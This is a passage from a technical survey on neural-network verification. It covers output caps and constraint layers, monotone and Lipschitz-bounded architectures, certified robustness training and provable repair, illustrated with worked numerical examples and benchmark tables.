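Suppose the output must not exceed b on a box. Let d(x) be the distance from the input x to the box, which is zero inside it, and choose a positive constant K. The capped network is

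F(x) = min(f(x), b + K·d(x)).

The second term equals b inside the box, so F is at most b there whatever weights f has. Outside the box, that term rises by K for each unit of distance from the box, so F can exceed b.

F is still a ReLU network. If an input x must lie between l and u, then ReLU(x − u) + ReLU(l − x) is its distance from that interval, and adding these terms over all inputs gives a suitable d. The minimum of two numbers a and c is c − ReLU(c − a). The cap therefore adds two ReLUs per input and one at the end for the minimum, and a verifier can check F for other properties as usual.

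In the running example, b is 2.5. With K = 2, the cap never changes f, because f is at most 2 on the square and rises by at most 2 for each unit of distance outside it. If training changed the weights so that f became 2·x1 + 4 on the square, F would equal f up to x1 = −0.75 and 2.5 from there on. Rounding cannot break this limit, because subtracting a nonnegative number from 2.5 never gives a computed result above 2.5.

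The cap does not reduce accuracy if the target function never exceeds it. Taking the minimum with the same number never moves two values further apart, and the cap leaves the target unchanged, so F is at least as close to the target as f is. However, a small K can reduce accuracy by cutting off a target function that rises steeply just outside the box.

Training can also get stuck, because F is constant wherever f exceeds the cap b inside the box, so examples there have no effect on the weights. A small penalty on this excess solves the problem, and the guarantee does not depend on the penalty.

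### Several outputs with joint limits

Many networks have several outputs that must satisfy limits together. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot whose network controls the torque at each joint. A fuse limits the total current, and a cable connector limits the current to each leg. Both limits depend on sums of torques, so clipping each torque to a fixed range would either allow some violations or rule out some safe combinations.

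Linear limits have the form Ay ≤ b, where y is the vector of outputs. The limits may depend on the input, and replacing b with b + K·d(x) again enforces the original limits only on a box. For example, let y1 and y2 be shares of a budget, so y1 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ 0 and y1 + y2 ≤ 1. The allowed outputs form a triangle. Suppose the network's last ordinary layer produces (1, 0.5), which exceeds the budget by half.

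An orthogonal projection moves this point to the nearest allowed one, (0.75, 0.25). For a single limit a·y ≤ c there is a formula,

y − a·ReLU(a·y − c)/‖a‖²,

but for several limits a solver generally has to find the nearest point for every input, during training as well as afterwards. *Pinet* (2025) makes this easier by adding auxiliary variables that split the constraints into two sets. There is a formula for projecting onto each set, though not in general for projecting onto their intersection.

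Another approach, from *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* by Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, has the network produce one number for each corner of the allowed set. Softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners. The output always lies inside the set and can come as close to the boundary as desired without reaching it. But a set can have a huge number of corners. In a path-planning test by Tordesillas and colleagues, a network of this type needed 1.87 million parameters, while RAYEN needed about 9,500.

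### Moving along a ray

RAYEN starts from a point strictly inside the allowed set. The network outputs a direction and a step length, and RAYEN shortens the step if it would leave the set. Because the set is convex, every point between the starting point and the boundary is allowed.

In the budget example, RAYEN would start from (1/3, 1/3), the point with the most room on all three limits. Moving from there to (1, 0.5) would raise y1 + y2 from 2/3 to 1.5. The sum reaches the limit of 1 after 40% of the move, so the layer stops at (0.6, 0.4). For linear limits, the layer only computes where the ray crosses each boundary and takes the nearest crossing. Similar formulas exist for several kinds of curved convex boundaries.

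The extra computation is small. Tordesillas and colleagues imposed 2,000 linear limits on 10,000 outputs in less than 0.9 milliseconds per input. In the path-planning test with linear limits, a network with RAYEN took 0.7 microseconds per input and one with an orthogonal projection took about 5,000. The objective value of RAYEN's paths was less than 1% above the optimum. Tordesillas and colleagues also used the layer on the four-legged robot, which stayed within all its torque limits in simulation and in reality.

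RAYEN works best when the allowed set is fixed, because the user can compute the interior point once, in advance. If the set changes with the input, the user needs an interior point for every version.

Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, provide such a point with a second network. This "safe network" is a linear function of the input, and an optimisation program chooses its coefficients so that its output satisfies every limit for all inputs in a bounded set. The ordinary "task network" is trained for accuracy. The final output is

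(1 − α)·(task output) + α·(safe output).

If the task output exceeds a limit by s and the safe output stays below it by t, then α = s/(s + t) brings the combination exactly to the limit. The layer computes this α for each violated limit and uses the largest. If the safe output in the budget example is (1/3, 1/3), α is 0.6 and the result is again (0.6, 0.4).

Constante Flores and colleagues trained such networks to find the cheapest way to run a power grid for a given demand. On their largest grid, with 1,527 outputs and about 1,500 constraints, the average cost was 1% above the optimum. The network took 2.5 milliseconds per input, compared with 5.5 for the commercial solver Gurobi. But Gurobi was faster in four of the six test problems, so the network saves time only when the problem is large enough. There may also be no linear safe network, even when every input has an allowed output.

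### Formulas for limits that change with the input

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, correct all the violated limits with one formula. If the outputs must satisfy l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u can all depend on the input, the corrected output is

y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

This holds because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, so multiplying the corrected output by A gives Ay with each entry clipped to its limits.

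The inverse in A⁺ exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so A can have at most as many rows as there are outputs. The budget example has three rows and two outputs, so the inverse doesn't exist. If we drop the limit y1 ≥ 0, the formula moves (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), but it moves (0, 2) to (−1, 2), where the first share is negative.

The layer works well when the condition on the rows holds. Min and Azizan trained a network to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. Its solutions satisfied every constraint and had an average objective of −14.10, compared with −14.28 for the solver IPOPT (lower is better). The network took 7 milliseconds to solve the test problems, compared with 1,182 for IPOPT. Training it took 17 times as long as training an ordinary network, whose solutions violated the constraints.

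*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on the rows. If the ordinary output violates a limit, its layer goes through combinations of the limits. For each combination, it projects the output onto the set where those limits hold with equality, and a second trained network can shift the result within that set. The layer then discards every result that violates another limit and, of the rest, keeps the one closest to the ordinary output.

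At least one candidate is always an allowed output, because any nonempty set defined by linear inequalities has a smallest face, such as a corner, where some of the inequalities hold with equality and the others also hold. The combination that defines this face gives such a candidate. The budget example has six combinations, three single limits and three pairs, and without a shift the layer returns (0.75, 0.25).

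With m limits, there are up to 2^m − 1 combinations. In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 inputs, a version that tries only some of the combinations took 0.7 seconds, and IPOPT took 26 seconds. HardNet took less than 2 milliseconds, but its output violated almost all the equations because there were more constraints than outputs. CAffNet's output can jump when two candidates are equally close, which matters if it controls a machine.

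### Do these layers limit what a network can learn?

An architecture is a universal approximator for a class of functions if its networks can approximate every function in the class to within any positive error. Ordinary ReLU networks have this property for continuous functions on a closed, bounded region. Networks with constraint layers can still have it for the functions that satisfy the constraints.

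Suppose a layer P leaves allowed outputs unchanged and increases the distance between any two outputs by at most a factor L. Let h be an allowed target function and f an ordinary network within ε of it. Then

‖P(f) − h‖ = ‖P(f) − P(h)‖ ≤ L·ε,

and we can make ε as small as we like. Orthogonal projection has L = 1. HardNet has some finite L on a bounded closed region if A changes continuously, which leads to Min and Azizan's theorem. They list the answer for RAYEN as unknown, but the same argument works for any fixed, bounded set with an interior point.

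CAffNet needs a different argument because its output can be discontinuous. With no shift, its output is the allowed point nearest to f. Since h is allowed and within ε of f, the layer moves f by at most ε, so the output is within 2ε of h.

These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Including the layer in training helps. Tordesillas and colleagues compared RAYEN with a version that produced the same outputs but ignored the layer when computing gradients. In the harder of the two path-planning problems, the objective value was 1.4% above the optimum for the normal version and 147% above it for the other. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer to a robot's network only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle.

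### Monotone networks

The simplest monotone network has no negative weights. If no input to a neuron falls, its pre-activation cannot fall, and neither can its ReLU's output. The same argument applies to each later layer. If the network has to be monotone in only some inputs, the first layer can have negative weights on the others. The running example is monotone in x1 because its only negative weight is on x2.

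*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) uses nonnegative weights to make networks monotone, and notes that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals min(x, 1), which never decreases as x increases, although both of its weights are negative.

With ReLUs, nonnegative weights are a severe restriction. A ReLU of a convex function is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights, so the whole network is convex. Once its output starts rising, it can't level off. For example, min(x, 1) equals 0, 1 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2. A convex function's value at 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2, so the network must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the three points, however many neurons it has.

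One remedy is to use a bounded activation function. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that networks with nonnegative weights and threshold activations, which jump from 0 to 1, can approximate any monotone function with a constant number of layers, though they may need many more neurons than unrestricted networks. Gradient descent cannot train through a jump, so in practice people use smooth versions such as the sigmoid. These have very small gradients away from zero, which slows training, and the network's output levels off outside the range of the training data even if the true trend continues.

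Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that unbounded activations are enough if they flatten out on alternating sides. The ReLU is flat on the left. Its reflection, −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), is flat on the right, and one reflected neuron is enough for the function above, since min(x, 1) = 1 + min(0, x − 1). Combining the two types gives

ReLU(1 + min(0, cx − 0.5)),

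which rises from 0 to 1 as cx goes from −0.5 to 0.5. For large c, this is almost a jump. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers of alternating types can match any monotone function at any finite set of points. The first two hidden layers separate the points, and the third has one neuron for each point, which is on only where the function is at least as high as at that point. The output layer then adds a nonnegative amount for each increase in value.

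Ordinary ReLUs with no positive weights work equally well. For nonnegative a and c, −a·ReLU(−cx) equals a·min(0, cx), so two layers with negative weights have the same effect as two layers with positive weights and a reflected ReLU between them. To avoid restricting the weights at all, Sartor and colleagues use layers of the form

W⁺·ReLU(h) + W⁻·ReLU(−h) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones. When h rises, ReLU(−h) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight reverses the direction. The layer is therefore monotone for every matrix W.

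### Minimum, maximum and a linear term

Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in 1997, compute several groups of affine functions with nonnegative weights, take the maximum within each group, and output the smallest of these maxima. The output is monotone because each affine function is monotone, and taking maxima and minima preserves monotonicity. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that Sill proved these networks universal for monotone functions, and that a smooth version from 2024 made them easier to train. In the original version, a single affine function determines the output at each input, so training on an example can adjust only that function.

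*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups, but it passes each maximum through a small monotone network in between. The paper proves that these networks are monotone and can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes on a unit box.

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the signs of the weights unconstrained. They start with a network g whose slope in each input lies between −λ and λ, then add λx for each input x that should have a monotone effect. The slopes in those inputs then lie between 0 and 2λ, so the sum is monotone in them. In the running example, the slope of f in x2 is never below −1, so f + x2 is monotone in both inputs. They train g with the linear term in place, so g can learn to cancel as much of that term as needed to fit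 the data.

Limiting each of g's slopes separately allows every combination of slopes within the limits. If the limit applied instead to the Euclidean length of the gradient, g could not have slope −λ in two inputs at once, so the sum could never be flat in both.

The LHCb experiment at the Large Hadron Collider used this architecture in 2022 to help decide which particle collisions to record. Collisions occur 40 million times per second, and most of the data must be discarded immediately. The physicists wanted unusually energetic or long-lived particles to count in a collision's favour, even when more extreme than any in the training data. A monotone network guarantees this even far outside the training data, where tests on known examples provide little evidence of how the network will behave.

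### Limited sensitivity and certified distances

The method of Nolte and colleagues depends on a limit on g's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which g can change. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices is an upper limit that is easy to compute. This limit holds because a matrix W can enlarge a change by at most a factor of its norm, ‖W‖, and a ReLU cannot enlarge a change at all.

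*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) keeps the product of the weight matrices' norms at or below a chosen λ. In a network with D layers, the method scales down any matrix whose norm exceeds the D-th root of λ. The guarantee holds throughout training and for all inputs.

A limit on sensitivity gives a quick proof of local robustness. Let the size of a change be the largest change in any single input, and suppose each class's score has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. If the correct class leads every other class by at least m, a change of size r can lower its score by at most L·r and raise another by at most L·r. The lead is then at least m − 2·L·r, so the answer cannot change if

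r < m/(2L).

After one run of the network, a subtraction and a division give a certified distance for any input.

The running example's classifier outputs "yes" where f is at least 1. Because it compares one score with a fixed number, the factor of 2 is not needed. At (0.8, 0), f is 1.6 and the true Lipschitz constant of f is 2, so the certified distance is 0.6/2 = 0.3. This is exact, since f = 1 at (0.5, 0). When input changes are measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Both layers of the example have norm 2, so multiplying their norms gives an upper bound of 4 on the Lipschitz constant, which reduces the certified distance to 0.6/4 = 0.15.

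The absolute value function shows the cause of this loss. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 in separate rows, so its norm is 1. The second layer adds the two results, so its norm is 2. The product of the norms is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. The product is too large because it allows for both ReLUs being active at once, when at most one is active for any x.

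### Sorting instead of ReLUs

When the architecture enforces a loose bound, it restricts what the network can compute. A network that computes |x| would need one of its weight matrices halved to keep the product of their norms at 1, and it would then compute |x|/2. Nolte and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Huster and others that no ReLU network with this limit can compute |x|.

Anil and others explained the problem in 2019 in terms of gradients. For the output to have slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere, no layer can shrink the gradient. A ReLU that is off sets its part of the gradient to zero. Other activations that act on one number at a time do not help, because an increasing function with slope 1 almost everywhere is a straight line.

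GroupSort divides a layer's pre-activations into groups and sorts each group by size. Sorting changes only the order of the numbers, so it never shrinks the gradient. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x and −x, GroupSort sorts them, and the last layer outputs the larger one. Both layers have norm 1.

The running example also benefits, because it can be written as max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1). The first layer can compute half of each of these four numbers, and the last layer can output twice the largest.

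| Function | Activation | First layer's norm | Last layer's norm | Product | True Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Absolute value | GroupSort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example | ReLU | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Running example | GroupSort | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With GroupSort, the certified distance at (0.8, 0) is the exact value, 0.3. According to Nolte and colleagues, Anil and others proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their layers can approximate every function with the chosen Lipschitz constant. GroupSort networks are also piecewise linear, and a verifier for ReLU networks can handle them because the larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b).

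### Orthogonal layers and distance neurons

A weight matrix can also shrink the gradient. Limiting its norm to 1 prevents it from stretching any vector but still lets it shorten many. If distances are Euclidean, an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector because it only rotates or reflects them.

Gradient descent normally makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal at each step. One solution is to train a matrix S that satisfies Sᵀ = −S, and use its matrix exponential exp(S) as the weights. The transpose of exp(S) is exp(−S), which is also its inverse, so exp(S) is orthogonal for every such S. With two neurons, S contains one free number t, and exp(S) is a rotation by the angle t. Brosowsky and colleagues mention an earlier use of this method in recurrent networks, where repeated multiplication by the same matrix can make gradients vanish or explode. But a layer with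 fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length, because it must map some nonzero vectors to zero.

An architecture can also limit the Lipschitz constant of several layers together. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) does this for residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input. It expresses the limit for a whole block with several inner layers as a matrix inequality, and the architecture restricts the weights to those that satisfy it. An earlier method of this kind allowed only one inner layer per block.

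ℓ∞-distance networks replace the weighted sum itself. Each neuron has a vector of trainable numbers w and outputs

‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the largest difference between any entry of x and the matching entry of w, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, changing every entry of x by at most r changes the output by at most r. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 for every neuron and for the whole network, and no weight needs a limit. A single neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 computes |x|.

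Two layers of such neurons can approximate any function h with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. Choose a grid of points p, and let the first layer compute the distance from x to each of them. For a large enough constant C, a second-layer neuron with the entries h(p) + C as its w and with b = −C outputs the largest value of

h(p) − ‖x − p‖∞

over all grid points. This never exceeds h(x), because h cannot fall faster than the distance grows. If some grid point is within δ of x, it is also at least h(x) − 2δ. A finer grid makes the error as small as desired, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

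Training is difficult because, at almost every input, only the entry with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so a gradient step changes only one entry of w and the constant b.

### What resists construction?

Building in one guarantee can break another. Suppose f(x) = x + 3, which is monotone, must be at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. With K = 2, the capped network outputs 1.5 at x = −1.5 but only 1 at x = −1, so it is no longer monotone. A simple fix here is to let the cap rise only to the right of the interval. The cap is then monotone, and so is the minimum of f and the cap. But someone has to notice the conflict and find a repair for each new combination of guarantees.

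Most of the layers above require the set of allowed outputs to be convex. RAYEN can also handle the image of a convex set under a known differentiable function, or a star-shaped set, which contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the set by a straight line that stays inside it. Tordesillas and colleagues leave general nonconvex sets to future work.

Properties of a larger system can be even harder to build in. In the example of the car in a crosswind, the network's output must stay between two linear limits that depend on the last two sensor readings, and capping the output from above and below could enforce this. But "the car stays on the road" describes a whole journey, and it took a separate proof to turn it into a condition on each steering command. A layer can't enforce a property like this until someone has found such a condition.

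An engineer who replaces a large network with a small one may want the two networks' outputs to differ by at most δ. Clipping the small network's output to within δ of the large one's guarantees this, but it requires running the large network on every input, which defeats the purpose of replacing it.

No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input. Its scores are continuous, so any path from an input of one class to an input of another passes through a point where the two highest scores are equal, and the certified distance there is zero. A Lipschitz limit applies everywhere, but the distance it certifies has to be computed separately for each input.

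Correctness of the predicted label cannot be built into the architecture, for a different reason. A cap on the scores could force the right label in a box around each labelled photograph, but not for new photographs outside those boxes. Guaranteeing the right label everywhere would require a formula that gives it for every photograph, and that formula would make the network unnecessary. Without one, the architecture can rule out certain kinds of error but cannot ensure correct labels. For example, a network that gives every photograph the same label has a Lipschitz constant of zero and is monotone in every pixel.

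## Can a network be trained or repaired so that the proof succeeds?

Changing a network's weights until a proof succeeds is a middle course between verifying a finished network and choosing an architecture that guarantees the property. One can do this during training, by adding a computed bound to the loss, or afterwards, by repairing a network that failed verification. In both cases the architecture still allows weights that break the property, so the guarantee depends on a proof about the final weights.

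### The worst-case loss and its bounds

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on an example. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's lead over the other class. Training for local robustness would ideally minimise the worst-case loss, the largest loss anywhere in the box around each training input. But computing it exactly is as hard as verification (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*), so training has to use an estimate.

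Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst input an attack finds. This loss can be lower than the true worst case, because the attack may miss a worse input. Certified training replaces m with a sound lower bound on the lead, so its loss is at least as high as the true worst case.

In the running example, the classifier outputs "yes" where f is at least 1, so its lead at a "yes" input is f − 1. The table gives the estimates for the input (0.8, 0) when each coordinate can change by up to 0.2.

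| Where the lead comes from | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| The worst point in the box | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The classifier is robust on this box, but interval bounds cannot prove it. Suppose training changes the weights on x2 from 1 and −1 to c and −c. Near (0.8, 0) both ReLUs are on and the x2 terms cancel, so f stays equal to 2·x1. The interval bound on the lead becomes 0.2 − 0.4c, and the proof succeeds once c is below 0.5. But f equals c at (0, 1), so its value there falls from 1 towards 0 as c shrinks. The network becomes easier to verify partly by losing its ability to use x2.

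### Why do the loosest bounds often train best?

Tighter bounds estimate the worst-case loss more accurately, so one would expect them to give better training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network as the allowed change grew.

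| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN for the output, intervals inside the network | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, intervals gave the best result in five.

Jovanović and colleagues also proved that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for it certify at least as many images. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find those weights, and they suggest two reasons. One is that some bounds jump as the weights change. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line gives a lower bound of 1 when w is zero, but a bound close to 0 when w is slightly positive. The gradient on one side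 of the jump gives no information about the bound on the other side.

The other reason is sensitivity. As the first layer's weights shift steadily in one direction, an interval bound changes piecewise linearly. The CROWN and DeepZ bounds repeatedly divide by u − l, so they become ratios of high-degree polynomials, with many poor local optima where training can get stuck.

Every tighter relaxation in the table has at least one of these two flaws. This evidence is only suggestive, because the relaxations also differ in other ways. When Jovanović and colleagues modified relaxations to remove one flaw, they usually worsened another property, and no modified version did better than intervals.

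Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens narrow local optima. With an efficient version of this smoothing, certified accuracy rose from 90.04% to 91.88% for DeepPoly, which is equivalent to CROWN, but fell from 91.23% to 90.46% for intervals, whose loss was already well behaved. DeepPoly, the tighter relaxation, therefore overtook intervals. This is the best evidence that the difficulty lies in the optimisation.

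*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies how interval training affects the weights. For two layers without a ReLU between them, the exact half-width of the output is |W2·W1|·ε, while intervals give |W2|·|W1|·ε. The two agree only if, for each input and output, all the paths through the hidden neurons have the same sign. In the running example, x2 has one positive path and one negative path, so where both ReLUs are on, intervals give 4ε instead of the exact 2ε.

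This condition is very restrictive. If the combined matrix W2·W1 is 10 by 10 with no zeros, one can generally choose only 19 of its 100 signs freely. The team found that interval training pushes ReLU networks close to the condition, while training without intervals barely moves them towards it. That explains why the proofs succeed and why standard accuracy suffers.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

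Interval training restricts the weights heavily, so newer methods use less of it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) describe two of the most successful methods in *CTBench*, a library and benchmark for certified training.

SABR first attacks the network to find a bad input, then computes the interval loss on a small box around that input. If necessary, it shifts the small box to keep it inside the original box. In the running example, the attack finds a point with x1 = 0.6. If the small box has a quarter of the original width, it covers x1 from 0.6 to 0.7. The interval bound on the lead is then 0.1, and the loss is 0.64.

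MTL-IBP computes both losses on the full box and takes a weighted average,

(1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(interval loss).

With α = 0.5, the example's loss is 0.70. De Palma calls a loss "expressive" if a parameter like α can move it continuously from the adversarial loss to the interval loss.

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are not guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, because SABR ignores most of the box and MTL-IBP gives weight to an attack that may have failed to find the worst input. A low loss therefore doesn't prove that the property holds. After training, a verifier has to check the full box around each input, usually with branch and bound.

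### How much have the newer methods gained?

Papers on certified training often took their results for competing methods from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. For CTBench, Mao, Balauca and Vechev reimplemented the methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised the data between layers, and tuned every method systematically. The table gives their results for a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

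| Training | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 |
| Intervals | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

Ordinary training reached a standard accuracy of 91.27%. The zeros for adversarial training are extrapolated from the first ten images, because the verifier failed on all of them with 1,000 seconds for each. Attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images at the smaller radius, so many of these networks' answers may well be robust, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

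Mixing attacks into training clearly helps at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, the three certified methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and the newer ones improve mainly in standard accuracy.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods at a single setting each, because every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They trained each method with 300 settings per benchmark and kept those that no other setting beat on both measures. At ε = 2/255, SABR reached 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy. An older method that combines CROWN with intervals improved from 67.60% and 57.11% in CTBench to 76.33% and 60.94%, so poor tuning had exaggerated the progress made since that method. At 8/255, they found only marginal gains since interval training began.

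Even these figures are probably too high, because researchers commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on a fifth of the training images instead, every method did worse at 2/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain some of the drop.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) starts from an adversarially trained "teacher" network, which is accurate but can't be verified. It trains a second network to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities on attacked inputs, and adds the interval loss. At 2/255, the second network has 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 88.67% and about zero for the teacher. At 8/255, its standard accuracy is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's.

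Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on all their benchmarks, but they compared their method with the CTBench results. Their method reached 28.19% on TinyImageNet, while MTL-IBP reached 30.67% with the settings that Kaulen and colleagues found, so tuning can evidently matter as much as a new method.

### Training for stable ReLUs

An older approach aims at the verifier's running time directly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a penalty for each ReLU that the bounds l and u leave unstable. The penalty is

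−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is negative. If the ReLU is unstable, the product is negative, and the penalty rises towards 1 as the bounds move away from zero.

In the running example, each ReLU has a penalty of 0.995 on the full square, where l = −2 and u = 2, and −0.90 on the small box around (0.8, 0), where l = 0.4 and u = 1.2. The penalty is nearly flat around 0.995, so it mostly affects ReLUs that are already close to stable.

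Xiao and colleagues first set many of the weights to zero, which alone made some intractable verification problems solvable. The stability penalty then made verification with a mixed-integer program another 4 to 13 times faster.

Certified training has a similar effect without a separate penalty. In CTBench's tests on digits with ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable ReLUs as a strong adversarial method. Penalising loose bounds has also been used outside robustness. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds interval bounds to the training loss of networks that will later be part of an optimisation problem, where loose bounds slow the solver.

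A penalty on the Lipschitz constant can serve the same purpose. Le and colleagues used one to reduce the computed upper bound on the constant of their large image decoder from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified bound on the average pixel error fell to 0.08 from above 1, which is useless when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Unlike the architectures that cap the constant, the penalty only encourages a low value, so they still had to compute the bound after training.

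### Repair by linear programming

If a verifier finds a counterexample after training, one may prefer to repair the network instead of retraining it. This is difficult because changing a weight also moves the boundaries where ReLUs switch on or off, so the output depends on the weights in a complicated way.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network without moving its linear regions by using two copies of it. One copy keeps the original weights and is used only to determine which ReLUs are on. The other uses this on/off pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes the weights of one of its layers. At any fixed input, the output is therefore an affine function of the weights being changed.

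Suppose the running example had to satisfy f ≤ 1.8 on the square, which it violates at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Let the second copy compute a·x1 + b·x2 for the first ReLU and c·x1 + d·x2 for the second, starting from a = b = c = 1 and d = −1. The output is affine on each of the four triangles, so it is enough to impose the limit at their corners:

| Triangle | Output | Conditions at the corners |
|---|---|---|
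| Right | (a + c)·x1 + (b + d)·x2 | a + b + c + d ≤ 1.8 and a − b + c − d ≤ 1.8 |
| Upper | a·x1 + b·x2 | a + b ≤ 1.8 and b − a ≤ 1.8 |
| Lower | c·x1 + d·x2 | c − d ≤ 1.8 and −c − d ≤ 1.8 |

The output is always 0 on the left triangle and at the centre of the square. All the conditions are linear in a, b, c and d, so a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies them. If the program minimises the largest change in any one weight, it shrinks all four weights by 10%, and the output becomes 0.9·f.

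In exact arithmetic, the repaired network satisfies the limit at every point of the polytope. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the second copy would work, but one can try another layer. But the method has to list every linear region in the polytope, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's polytope experiments used only lines and two-dimensional planes.

Repair can also damage correct behaviour. In the example, f(0.55, 0) falls from 1.1 to 0.99, so the classifier's answer changes from "yes" to "no" at a point that never violated the limit. This can happen because the program minimises the change in the weights, not the change in the answers. Extra conditions can preserve the answers, but only for chosen inputs.

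The output may also become discontinuous. For example, reducing a and c to 0.8 and leaving b and d unchanged also satisfies all the conditions. At (1, 1), the formula for the right triangle then gives 1.6 and the formula for the upper triangle gives 1.8, so the output jumps at their border.

### Local patches and later repairs

REASSURE, a method from Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2022), leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network for the faulty linear region. It first builds a function s(x) out of ReLUs that is 1 on the region and falls to 0 just outside it. If p(x) is the affine correction needed and K is a number larger than |p(x)| for every input of interest, the patch is

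ReLU(p + K·s − K) − ReLU(−p + K·s − K).

Where s = 1, this equals p. Where s = 0, both ReLUs output 0, so the patch has no effect. In the running example, p = −0.2·x1 on the right triangle turns 2·x1 into 1.8·x1, which satisfies the limit there.

The patched network is continuous, and its outputs change only in the region and a thin strip around it. Other faulty regions therefore need their own patches, including the upper and lower triangles of the example, which also violate the limit. A large network may have an enormous number of faulty regions, each requiring extra neurons.

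*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps the ordinary architecture and avoids listing the linear regions. The method changes the weights so that all corners of the input polytope share one activation pattern, which makes the network affine on the polytope, as in POLICE. It then imposes the property at the corners. The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of corners.

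### Feeding counterexamples back into training

A simpler method is to add each counterexample to the training data, train the network further, and run the verifier again. Repeating these steps may eventually produce a network for which the verifier can prove the property, but this is not guaranteed.

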